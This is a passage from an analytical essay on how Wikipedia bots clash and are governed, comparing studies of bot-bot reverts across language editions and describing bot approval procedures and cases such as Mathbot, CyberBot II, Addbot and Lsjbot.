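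Wikipedia's practice of linking a bot to a named operator helps people complain, and it may therefore also remind other operators that wasting the bot's work wastes somebody's time. Operators get no such reminder when they deal with an anonymous crawler. The finding also makes studies harder to compare, because von Schenk and colleagues found that more than 160 earlier studies handled the machines' payoffs in very different ways.

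In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, participants in Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with people, even people who seemed to come from the other culture, unless the machine's virtual face expressed an intention to cooperate. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) compared the same two countries and found that Americans took advantage of cooperative artificial agents more than of cooperative people. Japanese participants treated the two more alike.

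This finding is close to the claim that an operator community's culture affects how its agents cooperate, but the participants made each choice themselves rather than instructing an agent. The difference between Japanese and American participants would affect agents only if it carried over into the instructions they write. It might not, because people can choose differently when they program a machine in advance.

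Agents can also influence people. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that people's experience with a cooperative or uncooperative bot carries over to how they treat one another. A community might therefore develop better norms because its bots behave well, and an observer who saw both could easily conclude, wrongly, that the norms had produced the bots' behavior.

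### From students to operators

Small stakes do not seem to explain the overuse in the Indiana experiments, where players could earn less than a dollar a round. Casari and Plott more than tripled the payments, and their players still overused the pool. The Colombian villagers earned slightly more than a day's wage in a few hours and overharvested too. These experiments don't show whether a promise made in conversation would hold against a large commercial gain, because none of the players stood to gain that much by breaking one.

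The games were also short, and the players often knew when they would end. In a two-round version of the trust game that Ostrom describes, 20 of 23 receivers returned more than the sender had given up in the first round. Of the senders who had come out ahead, 19 trusted again in the second round, which everyone knew was the last, and only 7 of them made a profit. Operators seldom know which of their encounters will be the last, so they may find cooperation easier to sustain. But a two-hour session cannot reproduce a clash as long as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot.

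In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but doubts that it explains much cooperation outside it. People in real communities, unlike anonymous players, can gossip about an offender or stop working with them. Both responses burden the punisher less than imposing a fine does. Wikipedia editors can also see who reverted whom, which would make blind revenge harder, but revenge on the right person easier, than it was for Herrmann and colleagues' students.

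The participants were not an operator community either. The students in the 16 places brought general attitudes to cooperation from their societies, not expectations about how a bot should behave. Participants who programmed a machine did so for one experiment and were never held responsible for it afterwards. When CyberBot II damaged references, the norm that mattered was that a developer should respond to complaints and fix the bot. Researchers cannot observe such a norm in an experiment that ends once the instructions are in place.

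These experiments also do not connect a group's norms to the agents its members instruct. To test that connection, an experiment could give every group the same written advice about the best total request rate, but let only some groups discuss it before each member programs a crawler. The crawlers would then share a server under identical rules. If crawlers from the groups that talked left more capacity free, better information could not explain the difference, and the experimenters could read the instructions to see how members had conveyed their agreement to the crawlers.

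## Records of Wikipedia bots undoing each other's edits

Wikipedia's records provide much of what laboratory studies lack. Operators run their bots for years and are accountable for them by name, and anyone can read every edit the bots have made. But nobody assigned bots or rules to the editing communities at random, and the records show what a bot changed but not always why. Two research teams have searched these records for clashes between bots and reached very different conclusions.

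### Measuring disagreement

Tsvetkova and colleagues used the edit histories of 13 language editions of Wikipedia, from the site's start in 2001 to 2010, or slightly later for some editions. They searched for accounts with some spelling of "bot" in the name and added accounts that Wikipedia's database listed as bots, which gave them 6,627 candidates. After checking the accounts' user pages, they kept 1,549 bots, each linked to its owner.

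Tsvetkova and colleagues found reverts using software that turns the full text of each version of an article into a short code, called a hash. If two versions have the same hash, someone has restored the earlier text and undone everything in between. The researchers counted this as a revert of whoever made the first change after the restored version. They treated all of one owner's bots as a single bot and left out cases in which bots undid their own edits or their owner's.

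They then used three measures to follow pairs of bots over time. *Latency* is the average logarithm of the time, in seconds, between one revert and the next. *Imbalance* is |*r*₁ − *r*₂|/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers of times each bot reverted the other. It is 0 when both bots reverted each other equally often and 1 when only one bot reverted the other. *Reciprocity* is the number of times a revert by one bot was followed by a revert by the other, divided by the maximum possible, *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1.

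Suppose bot A reverts bot B on two consecutive days, and B reverts A on the third. After 100 days A reverts B, and after another 100 days B reverts A. A has made three reverts and B two, so imbalance is 1/5, or 0.2. The reverting bot changed three times out of a possible four, so reciprocity is 0.75. The average of the logarithms of the gaps corresponds to 10 days, while the ordinary average is about 50 days. Using logarithms reduces the effect of a few long gaps on the average.

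By these measures, bots behaved quite differently from people. Reverts between two bots were typically a month apart, while those between people clustered around intervals of two minutes, a day and a year. In most human pairs the reverts went one way, but bots tended to revert each other back and forth, sometimes for years. The number of reverts between bots also grew over the decade, and the share of bot pairs with reverts in both directions did not fall. Tsvetkova and colleagues inferred that bot owners had not learned to spot clashes any faster.

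However, none of the three measures can distinguish wasted work from useful work. The bots that usefully add and remove notices on locked pages could have perfect reciprocity and no imbalance, and so could Mathbot and FrescoBot, which were wasting edits.

### The German and Portuguese figures

Over the ten years, a bot on the German Wikipedia reverted other bots 24 times on average, compared with 105 times on the English edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Human editors on the English edition reverted one another about 3 times on average. The table lists all 13 editions in order of reverts per edit, with figures from the supplement to the study by Tsvetkova and colleagues.

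| Edition | Bots | Bot-bot reverts per bot | Bot-bot reverts per 1,000 edits | Pairs with reverts in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 319 | 105 | 2 | 46% |
| Spanish | 204 | 72 | 3 | 53% |
| German | 178 | 24 | 4 | 43% |
| French | 225 | 59 | 4 | 47% |
| Hungarian | 116 | 67 | 4 | 54% |
| Czech | 122 | 59 | 5 | 57% |
| Romanian | 104 | 71 | 5 | 55% |
| Persian | 106 | 64 | 5 | 50% |
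| Japanese | 182 | 100 | 6 | 57% |
| Portuguese | 164 | 185 | 6 | 57% |
| Chinese | 151 | 103 | 6 | 59% |
| Hebrew | 124 | 84 | 6 | 59% |
| Arabic | 132 | 162 | 11 | 60% |

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release presented the difference between 24 reverts of other bots per German bot and 185 per Portuguese bot as a sign of German efficiency. It left out the paper's caveat that the Portuguese bots also edited more. Portuguese bots made nearly eight times as many of these reverts per bot as German bots, but only about one and a half times as many per edit. Because the published rates are rounded, the true ratio per edit could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9. English bots had the lowest rate per edit, although on average each had made more than four times as many such reverts as a German bot.

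The German and Portuguese editions also had similar patterns of clashes. Tsvetkova and colleagues sorted pairs of bots with more than five reverts into four types, based on how quickly and how evenly the bots reverted each other. The most even type made up 22% of German pairs and 20% of Portuguese pairs, and the fast, one-sided type made up 11% and 8%.

A larger difference remains between the English edition, with 2 reverts per 1,000 edits, and the Arabic, with 11. But dividing by edits may not be enough to make editions comparable. If two bots each edit *e* articles chosen at random from *N*, they will have about *e*²/*N* articles in common. If each edits 10,000 articles in an edition of a million, they overlap on about 100. If both double their edits, they overlap on about 400, so the overlap per edit doubles too. An edition whose bots make many edits relative to its number of articles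 should therefore have more reverts per edit, even if its operators are as considerate as any others.

Bots did a larger share of the editing in smaller editions, and Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that they probably encountered each other more often there. The share also varied among large editions. Geiger's chapter *The Lives of Bots* (2018, first published in 2011) gives figures of about 10% of edits on the Japanese Wikipedia and 30% on the French. Bот activity is unlikely to explain all the differences between editions, though, since the Japanese edition had more reverts per edit than the French.

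### A revert that was joint maintenance

Every comparison so far is based on the assumption that a revert between bots indicates disagreement. The bots Xqbot and DarknessBot, which Tsvetkova and her co-authors had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict, show how this assumption can be wrong. Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed what the two did on a page about relations between Japan and the United States.

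When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new title. If someone then renames the article again, the oldest title points to another redirect. Many bots look for these double redirects and change the oldest page to point straight to the article.

The title of the article on Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen between the two names. In July 2008 an editor replaced it with a longer dash, so the hyphen page became a redirect to the new title. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash. Within five hours, Xqbot changed the hyphen page to point to the title with spaces. That September, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the hyphen page to point to the title without them.

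| Date | Dash in the article's title | Where the hyphen page pointed | Who edited the hyphen page |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Without spaces | Title without spaces | A human editor |
| February 2009 | With spaces | Title with spaces | Xqbot |
| September 2009 | Without spaces | Title without spaces | DarknessBot |

DarknessBot's edit made the page identical to the July 2008 version, so the hashes match and the software counts the edit as a revert of Xqbot. But both bots had done the same job correctly, using the same published code. Any disagreement was among the human editors, and they may just have been following a style guide that changed. DarknessBot made 24 similar reverts within a few minutes because many other pages redirected to the same article.

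If Xqbot had made both corrections, Tsvetkova and colleagues would not have counted the revert, because they ignored self-reverts. Their count therefore depends on how many bots share a job. If *n* bots do the same work and each is equally likely to reach a page first, the chance that a different bot makes the second correction is 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0% with one bot, 50% with two and 90% with ten. An edition could have more bot-bot reverts simply because more of its volunteers run bots that fix redirects, which would not be a failure to cooperate.

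### How much of it was conflict?

Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 bot-bot reverts made in seven editions from 2001 to the end of 2016. They identified bots from Wikipedia's records of user rights and from lists that editors keep, so they could include bots without "bot" in their names. They found 561,936 of the reverts on articles and the rest on other pages, such as a noticeboard where some bots report suspected vandals and others remove reports that administrators have dealt with.

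Bots took a median of 62 days to revert another bot's edit to an article. In 93.9% of these reverts, the reverted bot never responded by reverting the other bot on the same article. Another 4.5% were part of exchanges in which each bot reverted the other once, and about 1.5% were part of longer exchanges.

This seems to contradict the table above, where between 43% and 60% of pairs had reverts in both directions, but Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair's reverts across all the articles in an edition. If one redirect bot corrects another's page in March and the other corrects one of the first bot's pages in June, the pair counts as reciprocal even though neither has responded to the other. A dispute over an article's content should produce repeated reverts on that article, so Geiger and Halfaker's measure is better here.

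Geiger and Halfaker also classified the reverts by the task the bots were doing. They wrote more than 60 search patterns to identify tasks from the short summaries bots leave with each edit, then checked random samples by hand against the actual changes. Fixing double redirects and maintaining links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts on articles.

Geiger and Halfaker cautiously estimate that at most 4% of the article reverts were genuine conflict. That limit includes every revert they could not classify, every revert with the word "revert" in its summary, and every fight they had identified. For a narrower estimate, they counted only reverts made within 180 days of the original edit as part of an exchange of more than one revert between the same two bots on the same page. After they removed known maintenance work, 3,007 reverts remained, or about 0.5%.

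The table shows how the work differed by edition. The last column adds up the reverts in the narrower estimate.

| Edition | Fixing redirects | Links between languages | Unclassified | Possible conflicts (narrow estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 49% | 1.1% | 2,245 |
| German | 2% | 96% | 2.6% | 97 |
| French | 6% | 91% | 1.8% | 61 |
| Spanish | 14% | 79% | 4.7% | 167 |
| Portuguese | 3% | 92% | 4.9% | 100 |
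| Japanese | 1% | 94% | 5.1% | 149 |
| Chinese | 9% | 89% | 1.9% | 188 |

The German and Portuguese editions have almost the same number of possible conflicts. Because these are counts rather than rates, they don't prove that conflict was equally common in both editions, but they give no sign of the eightfold difference reported in the press release.

Of the 1,732 reverts that met the narrow criteria and that Geiger and Halfaker identified as fights, 1,722 are in the English edition and 10 are in the German edition. This imbalance may partly reflect the two researchers' backgrounds, since English is their first language and both had edited the English Wikipedia for over ten years. They acknowledge that they have probably missed fights in other editions.

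Their knowledge may not explain the whole difference between editions. An unrecognised fight in Portuguese should have been counted among the unclassified reverts, which the narrow estimate includes. Even so, possible conflicts make up about 0.9% of article reverts in the English edition and 0.24% in the other six combined. Either bots fought more in the English edition, or some fights elsewhere had edit summaries that looked like routine work. The second is quite possible, because CyberBot II kept labelling its edits as source rescues while a bug made it delete the sources. That bug caused 396 reverts on 15 articles, so a few incidents can change an edition's total considerably.

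Geiger and Halfaker had some stake in the matter. Both had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, and Halfaker still did. He had also co-written a critical review of the work of Tsvetkova and colleagues in a Wikipedia newsletter (*Wikipedia bots fight*, by Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017). But Geiger and Halfaker published their code, data and samples, so readers can check their analysis for bias in Wikipedia's favor.

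### The case for real waste

Some of Tsvetkova and colleagues' conclusions still hold. Bots did sometimes undo each other's work for years without anyone stopping them, as Mathbot and FrescoBot did. In an interview, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Yasseri called this surprising because the bots were not competing and all had the same goal. Floridi concluded that even well-designed agents can produce bad results without rules or norms that promote collaboration. The clash between Mathbot and FrescoBot supports him, because a shared goal doesn't determine how a link should be formatted.

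The work on language links was also arguably wasteful even where no bots were in conflict. Before Wikidata, each edition stored its own list of links to the same article in other languages, so 13 editions needed 13 lists of 12 links each, or 156 links for one subject. If an editor renamed the English article, bots had to correct the lists in the 12 other editions, and if someone restored the old name, the bots had to correct all 12 again. Each correction in the second round could count as a bot-bot revert. Wikidata stores the links in a central database, so each rename needs only one correction.

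Geiger and Halfaker are right that these bots were doing what their communities had asked. But the arrangement was inefficient because it lacked infrastructure that could have spared everyone the extra work.

Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest instead that link bots reverted each other because the language editions had slightly different naming rules and bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Neither team counted how many of these reverts came from renamed articles and how many from conflicting conventions. Geiger and Halfaker removed about 16,500 reverts on language links as maintenance, although these met their criteria for a quick exchange on the same page. Adding them all to the possible conflicts would raise the narrow estimate from 0.5% to at most about 3.5% of the article reverts.

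Revert counts can also be misleading about when conflict ended. On English articles, they rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 by 2016. In 2013, Addbot removed old language links that Wikidata had made redundant, so the main cause of reverts may have disappeared in the same year that reverts peaked.

### What later work says

The two teams now interpret reverts more similarly than they did before. In *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and two co-authors now write that back-and-forth reverts between bots rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion, and that most are productive maintenance or reflect conflicts between the bots' owners. They still hold that machines reflect their developers' culture.

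Yasseri has nevertheless continued to use the original contrast. His draft handbook chapter, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024), states that the German edition had the lowest rate of bot-bot reverts and the Portuguese edition a rate seven times as high, and presents this as evidence for his claim about technology and culture. But the sevenfold gap is in reverts per bot, and the chapter leaves out the caveat about the volume of editing.

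*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a small follow-up by Newcomb and Mangane, supports Geiger and Halfaker on measurement. Newcomb and Mangane examined four busy bots on the English Wikipedia during three weeks of January 2019. AvicBot reverted its own edits thousands of times because it kept lists of pages up to date and the lists often returned to an earlier state. Human editors reverted many of AnomieBOT's edits, but 93% of those on articles were reverted together with a human's edit. Typically, one person made a poor change, the bot tidied it up, and another person then removed both. Newcomb and Mangane found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. However, they read only small samples of edits from one edition, so their findings cannot be used to compare communities.

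### Testing the cultural claim

Neither team measured how each Wikipedia edition governs its bots, so neither tested the cultural claim directly. Tsvetkova and colleagues compared editions by language, while Geiger and Halfaker examined what kinds of reverts the bots made.

Geiger and Halfaker's data show little variation between editions to explain. In each of their seven editions, bot-bot reverts made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles, so the highest rate was at most twice the lowest, even before excluding redirects and language links. An edition's rate can differ about as much between studies. Tsvetkova and colleagues put the English edition's rate at 0.2%, less than half of Geiger and Halfaker's figure, probably in part because their data end before the 2013 peak.

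In the supplement to Tsvetkova and colleagues' study, the English and Spanish Wikipedias had the highest rates of human reverts per edit but the lowest rates for bots. Across the 13 language editions, the rank correlation between the human and bot rates is about −0.4. With so few editions, this could easily be chance, and a community that argues about politics might still be strict about bots. But the rates don't support the idea that bots revert one another more in communities where people do.

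The 13 editions are also not independent tests. The bot counts in the table above add up to 2,127, but there were only 1,549 different bots, so many must have worked in several editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that bots tended to revert each other on the same subjects across editions, such as Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. A single renamed article could cause reverts in a dozen editions at once. Some of the reverts on the Portuguese Wikipedia may therefore have had little to do with Portuguese speakers.

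Because of this overlap, comparing editions mainly tests the influence of host communities' norms rather than operator communities' norms. Yasseri's chapter mentions editorial guidelines, regulatory practices, language and the habits of the people who program and run bots. When an operator runs the same bot in ten editions, the operator's habits are the same in all ten, so any difference in how the bot fares must come from something else, such as the host's rules, its editors' vigilance, or which other bots it encounters there.

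The rules may not differ much between language editions. According to the English Wikipedia's bot policy, other editions may have different policies. But Geiger and Halfaker report that the dozens of editions with their own policy or approval process generally modelled them on the English one, and that small editions can rely on a stricter global process. They knew of only one detailed study of bot governance in another language, on the German Wikipedia. They also suggest that stronger bot policies may have reduced conflict over time, which would support the claim that governance matters. Their evidence is that the time between an edit and its revert grew. The English median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016. But they acknowledge that removing old language links would have had the same effect.

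### A study that could settle the matter

Many bots worked in several editions, so researchers could compare how often the same two bots clashed under different host communities. The link bots from before 2013 are the best candidates because they did nearly the same work in every edition. If a pair clashed equally often everywhere, the cause would probably be the bots' design. If it clashed less in some editions, researchers could then look for what those communities did differently.

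The outcome measure should be the number of conflicts per meeting, where two bots meet if both edit the same article within a set period. This accounts for the volume of editing better than the number of conflicts per edit does. Fluent readers of each edition's language would need to judge a sample of its reverts, without knowing what the researchers expected to find there. That would remove the advantage that English has in Geiger and Halfaker's study.

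Researchers would also have to code each edition's governance year by year. They could record whether bots needed approval and a trial run, whether operators had to answer complaints, and how easily an administrator could block a bot. These are mostly rules, so to measure norms, researchers could survey editors or read old discussions to see how people reacted to an operator who ignored a complaint. Two editions with the same written policy might have very different norms.

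A simple statistical model would then be

conflicts per meeting = *pair* + *edition* + *year* + *b* × *governance*.

The first term differs for each pair of bots and accounts for their code. The second covers whatever stays the same in an edition, including its language, and the third covers changes that affect every edition in a given year. *b* then measures whether conflict falls in an edition when its governance changes, compared with editions whose governance stays the same that year. Researchers could estimate separate effects for rules and norms. Changes that reached editions at different times, as Wikidata may have done, would need their own term.

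Communities may still tighten their rules in response to trouble, as with the forest guards in India. Conflict might then fall after a new rule only because it had already peaked. Researchers should check whether conflict was already rising or falling before the change. An experiment would be better. For example, a host could send randomly chosen operators a notice whenever their bot and another had reverted each other twice on the same page, and then measure how long the conflicts lasted.

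Researchers could test the effect of operators' norms, as well as those of the host edition, by recording which edition each operator mainly belongs to. If shared norms among operators matter, two bots in the Portuguese edition should stop undoing each other's edits sooner when their operators belong to the same edition than when they belong to different ones. The comparison would have to use pairs of bots that do similar work and control for whether the operators share a language, since operators who can read each other's messages may resolve conflicts faster whatever their norms are.

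All of this would be difficult because conflicts between bots are rare. If reverts between bots are 0.5% to 1% of bot edits to articles and only 0.5% of those reverts are conflicts, there are 25 to 50 conflicting reverts per million edits. By the narrow estimate, the Portuguese Wikipedia had only 100 possible ones in some 15 years. Even if better norms halved that number, one badly timed bug like CyberBot II's could hide the whole effect, so researchers would need to count separate incidents, not individual reverts.

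## How Wikipedia communities approve and correct bots

On the English Wikipedia, an operator has to persuade other editors that a bot is worth having before it may edit articles. Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to high standards because they can edit much faster than people, other editors look less closely at each edit, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage. A committee called the Bot Approvals Group, which has existed in some form since 2004, judges the requests. Anyone who wants to join explains why on a public page, and the community has seven days to comment. Its members are therefore accountable to the people who use the encyclopedia, and in the field studies of commons, this kind of accountability was the factor most closely linked with success.

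### From request to trial

The operator files a public request for one defined task. The request states exactly what the bot will do and how often it will run, and links to discussions in which editors agreed they want the work done. The operator should also be an editor in good standing with experience in similar work. A company that had never edited Wikipedia would struggle to meet this condition, so the procedure mostly admits existing editors.

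Some tasks are nearly always off limits. A bot may not correct spelling without supervision, for example, because it cannot reliably tell a mistake from a deliberate spelling.

If a request looks sound, a member of the group usually approves a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any damage. On Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, in *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an editor complained that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, and suggested limiting new bots to five edits a minute. Someone replied that trials typically ended after 50 or 100 edits. Capping the total number of edits seems the better safeguard, because at five edits a minute the faulty bot could still have made 600 edits in those two hours.

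After the trial, the group approves the task, declines it or asks for a longer trial. It can skip the trial when a trusted operator proposes something simple. The bot's account must be separate from the operator's, its name should show that it is automated, and its user page must identify the operator. Once the task is approved, a bureaucrat, an editor with the power to grant user rights, marks the account as a bot, which hides its edits from the standard list of recent changes. This keeps routine corrections from crowding the list, but it also means that fewer people see the bot's mistakes.

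The requirements for a working bot are a mixture of norms, rules and software:

| Requirement | What supports it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval for each new task | Any administrator can block a bot that runs without it | Rule |
| Make at most twenty edits a minute unless the group explicitly allows more | The policy text calls this a "generally-accepted norm" | Mainly a norm |
| Describe each edit informatively in its summary | The group makes this a condition of approval | Rule |
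| Reply promptly and politely to complaints | The group can withdraw approval, but editors judge what is prompt and polite | Rule that depends on a norm |
| Edit only while logged in | New bots must include a check that stops them if they lose their login | Rule and software |

If bots behaved better after a community adopted such a policy, any of the three could have caused the improvement. A study that recorded only whether an edition had a bot policy could not show which one did.

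An editor who notices a fault normally writes to the operator first. Many bots also have a stop button that other editors can use. If the problem is urgent or the operator doesn't answer, the editor can ask for a block at the administrators' noticeboard. Anyone who thinks the Bot Approvals Group wrongly approved or refused a task can take the matter to a separate noticeboard for bots, where editors may add conditions or withdraw the approval. The group has no authority over operators' conduct, so complaints about it go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures, which end with an elected Arbitration Committee.

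These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but blocking a bot often serves more to stop the software than to punish its operator. The operator can usually keep editing, fix the code and ask to run the bot again. This makes it easier for an administrator to act quickly on incomplete information.

### A norm that a bot enforced too well

In December 2006 a bot called HagermanBot began adding signatures to unsigned comments. Geiger describes the case in *The Lives of Bots*, a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011). Signing comments was already a norm, and people sometimes added missing signatures by hand. One member of the Bot Approvals Group asked for a demonstration and approved the bot about a day later. Nobody else took part in the discussion.

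A growing number of editors then objected. They had tolerated other people occasionally correcting them days or weeks later, but not a program that corrected every omission immediately. The dispute ended when editors were given a way to opt out. According to Geiger, that compromise rested on an understanding that, in one administrator's words, "bots ought to be better behaved than people".

HagermanBot worked as programmed and enforced a real norm, but it did not account for the community's unwritten tolerance for exceptions. An operator who translates a norm into code may have to decide how strictly it should apply, and other editors may discover only afterwards that they disagree. According to the current policy, agreements among a few people on a quiet discussion page have often caused trouble once more editors heard of them.

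### How editors settled clashes between bots

Approval did not prevent the best-known clashes. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 over the format of links in lists of mathematical topics. A trial would probably have missed the problem, because Mathbot maintained only 54 lists. If, for illustration, FrescoBot had 100,000 pages to correct and its trial covered 100 of them at random, the chance that the trial included any of Mathbot's lists would be about 5%. Even if it had included one, Mathbot would not have restored the old format until its next daily update, and by then everyone might have stopped checking the trial edits.

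FrescoBot's corrections also changed nothing that a reader could see. Under the current policy, such edits are cosmetic and usually allowed only as part of a more substantial edit. The policy also says that other editors should write to the operator, rather than revert, if a cosmetic edit would be acceptable as part of a more substantial one. That advice is sensible, but Mathbot's developer had not decided to revert anything, so a norm against reverting could not change the bot's behavior until someone told the developer what was happening.

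Geiger and Halfaker found a deeper disagreement behind Mathbot's lists. Mathbot also linked to redirects and disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. Mathematics editors found a complete index useful for organising their work, but English Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles, and several other bots kept replacing them. Mathbot's developer wanted those bots to make an exception for his lists, but their operators thought a working index did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles.

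The argument moved from the developer's discussion page to the mathematics editors' page, and then to a separate debate with an informal vote. Participants advertised the debate widely to bring in outsiders. Dozens of people took part, and for some it became personal. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the article lists and keep separate, complete lists in the mathematics editors' own project space.

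Both sides got most of what they wanted because the site had somewhere else to put the index. But a quicker settlement might have been harder to defend. The operators had approval for conflicting tasks, so somebody had to decide which task should give way, and the wider debate gave that decision more legitimacy than a private deal would have.

By contrast, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II had compatible tasks and developers who agreed with each other. In July 2016 a bug made them revert each other 396 times on 15 articles, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Most of the safeguards did not stop this. The group had approved both tasks, about ten reverts a day was far below any speed limit, and CyberBot II's edit summaries still described its deletions as rescues. The reverts ended after several editors complained and the developer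 switched the bot off, fixed the bug and posted an explanation.

Operators sometimes act before anyone complains. In August 2009 editors decided to rename a category of video games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles. The administrator forgot to update a page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved the articles back and Cydebot moved them again. No rule would have detected the mistake, but RussBot's developer noticed it because he watched his bot closely. He corrected the page and wrote to Cydebot's developer about avoiding a repeat.

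Geiger and Halfaker report that Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every genuine conflict the study found. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how they searched, because a conflict that editors have discussed leaves complaints and explanations that make it easier to recognise than one nobody has noticed. Their data also cover only bots that ran, so they don't include bots that the Bot Approvals Group rejected and that would have conflicted with others. The cases are better evidence that operators correct faults than of how many faults the approval process prevents.

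### Addbot and Wikidata

In March 2013 a bot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in 20 days. Geiger and Halfaker open their study with this episode because it looks like the worst bot conflict ever, although they consider it one of the best examples of coordination. (The figure exceeds their own count of bot-bot reverts on English articles for the whole year, perhaps because one edit can undo several earlier ones.)

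The bot was Addbot, run by Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organisation that supports Wikipedia. Addbot checked whether Wikidata had an article's links to other language editions and, if it did, removed the copies from the article.

Shoreland asked the English Bot Approvals Group on 14 February to approve his 32nd proposed task for Addbot, and the group did so within two days. He also sought approval from many other editions and got global approval for those too small to have their own procedure. A central page showed which communities had agreed and where the bot would run. Addbot finished the job without major objections.

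Infrastructure is a strong alternative explanation to norms for the fall in reverts between bots after 2013. Once bots no longer had lists to maintain, they could not undo one another's changes to them, however careless their operators were. On this view, the move to a database reduced the reverts, and the approvals made that move orderly.

Editors still had to agree to use Wikidata, because link bots could have gone on editing the old lists. English Wikipedia's policy now directs these bots to add links on Wikidata instead, except for jobs that Wikidata can't handle, such as linking to one section of an article. They may remove a link from an English article only if Wikidata already has it. Without these rules for using the database, some operators might have maintained two competing sets of links.

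Agreement alone would not have been enough either. As long as each edition kept its own lists, even considerate operators would have had to correct them whenever someone renamed an article. The database removed the need for this work, and the approvals and rules got people to stop doing it the old way. This resembles the forests where rules and cooperative values worked best together, so it makes little sense to credit a fixed share of the improvement to the database or to the approvals and rules.

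The episode is weaker evidence about how norms work when editions' interests conflict. Once Wikidata held the links, almost nobody gained by keeping the copies, so the editions faced something close to a coordination problem. Their quick approval shows that they had good ways to reach agreement, but not that they would have agreed if one edition had stood to lose.

### Procedures in other editions

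Other Wikipedia editions generally modelled their bot policies on the English edition's, which should make bots easier to compare across editions but gives researchers less variation in policy to study.

Geiger and Halfaker describe a case study of the German edition by Müller-Birn and colleagues, who looked at both bots and features built into Wikipedia's software. In their view, both let developers put community agreements into practice, and German editors' debates about software were also debates about social norms. In one case, a developer had approval for one task and then had the bot do more, which caused controversy. The English edition requires separate approvals to avoid this kind of controversy, so the two communities seem to have had similar expectations.

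Müller-Birn and colleagues also warn that building rules into infrastructure makes them easier to enforce but harder to change. Wikidata is a good example, because a Wikipedia edition that once controlled the links in its own articles now depends on a database with its own editors and bot policy.

The global process for small editions is stricter, which seems reasonable because those editions have few people to notice a fault. Global decisions bring in more expertise, but they give local editors less influence over which bots run in their encyclopedia.

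Editions differ more in how many people can intervene. Geiger and Halfaker put the number of administrators at about 1,250 in English, 200 in German, 150 in French and 75 in Chinese. Dividing these figures by the number of bots that Tsvetkova and colleagues counted in each edition gives roughly 4 administrators per bot in English, 1 in German, 0.7 in French and 0.5 in Chinese. The English edition also had the fewest reverts per edit and the Chinese the most. These figures support only weak conclusions, because the counts come from different years and most of the reverts were not conflicts. Still, an edition's capacity to respond may matter as much as the wording of its policy.

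### The same article-writing bot in several communities

The Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson ran Lsjbot, a bot that writes encyclopedia articles, on the Wikipedias in Swedish and two languages of the Philippines, Cebuano and Waray. The operator and basic method stayed the same while the host community changed, which allows a comparison between communities. Phiddian (2025), in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*, explains that the bot takes facts from databases, mostly about species and places, and puts them into a few hundred prepared sentences. Johansson told Malmö University that he had come across poor machine-generated articles and thought he could do better.

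The Swedish edition accepted the bot after a long discussion, and by June 2013 it had written almost half of the edition's first million articles. Johansson later stopped because enough editors had changed their minds. In *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*, Wilson (2020) quotes him as saying that "opinions shifted" in Sweden, while Waray editors could not reach a consensus on automatic articles. By then, the bot had written 5,331,028 of the 5,378,570 articles in the Cebuano edition (99.12%).

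| Edition | How the community received Lsjbot | What happened to article creation |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | Editors agreed to it, then turned against it | Johansson stopped |
| Waray | Editors could not agree | Johansson stopped |
| Cebuano | Editors found many errors, and some worked with Johansson to improve the articles | It continued longest, and the bot has been largely inactive since 2021 |

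Johansson retired his bot himself, without anyone needing another bot to overpower it. He had followed the debates and gave them as part of his reason, which is fairly direct evidence that a host community's opinions can change what an agent does. However, this is his own account, and he was also disappointed by the bot's results. He had hoped that millions of articles would attract Cebuano readers and editors, but in 2025 the edition was still getting only tens of thousands of views a month from the Philippines, compared with more than 100 million for the English edition.

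The contrast between Swedish and Cebuano is harder to attribute to norms, because the bot's output may have differed between the two editions even though its method did not. Johansson is a native speaker of Swedish but is not fluent in Cebuano, his wife's language, and she helped him write the sentences. Volunteers found grammatical errors and some factual errors in the Cebuano articles. Wilson examined a random sample of 1,000 and thought most were surprisingly well constructed, though a well laid out page can still be badly translated.

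The Cebuano community also had far less capacity to object. According to Wilson, it had six administrators, each responsible for nearly 900,000 articles, compared with about 5,000 per administrator in the English edition. When so few people can check or discuss a bot's work, the fact that it keeps running is poor evidence that the community approves. A proposal to delete the whole edition failed in 2018. The organised Philippine Wikipedia community strongly opposed it, but the decision was about whether to keep the encyclopedia, including the articles people had written, rather than whether they wanted more articles by Lsjbot.

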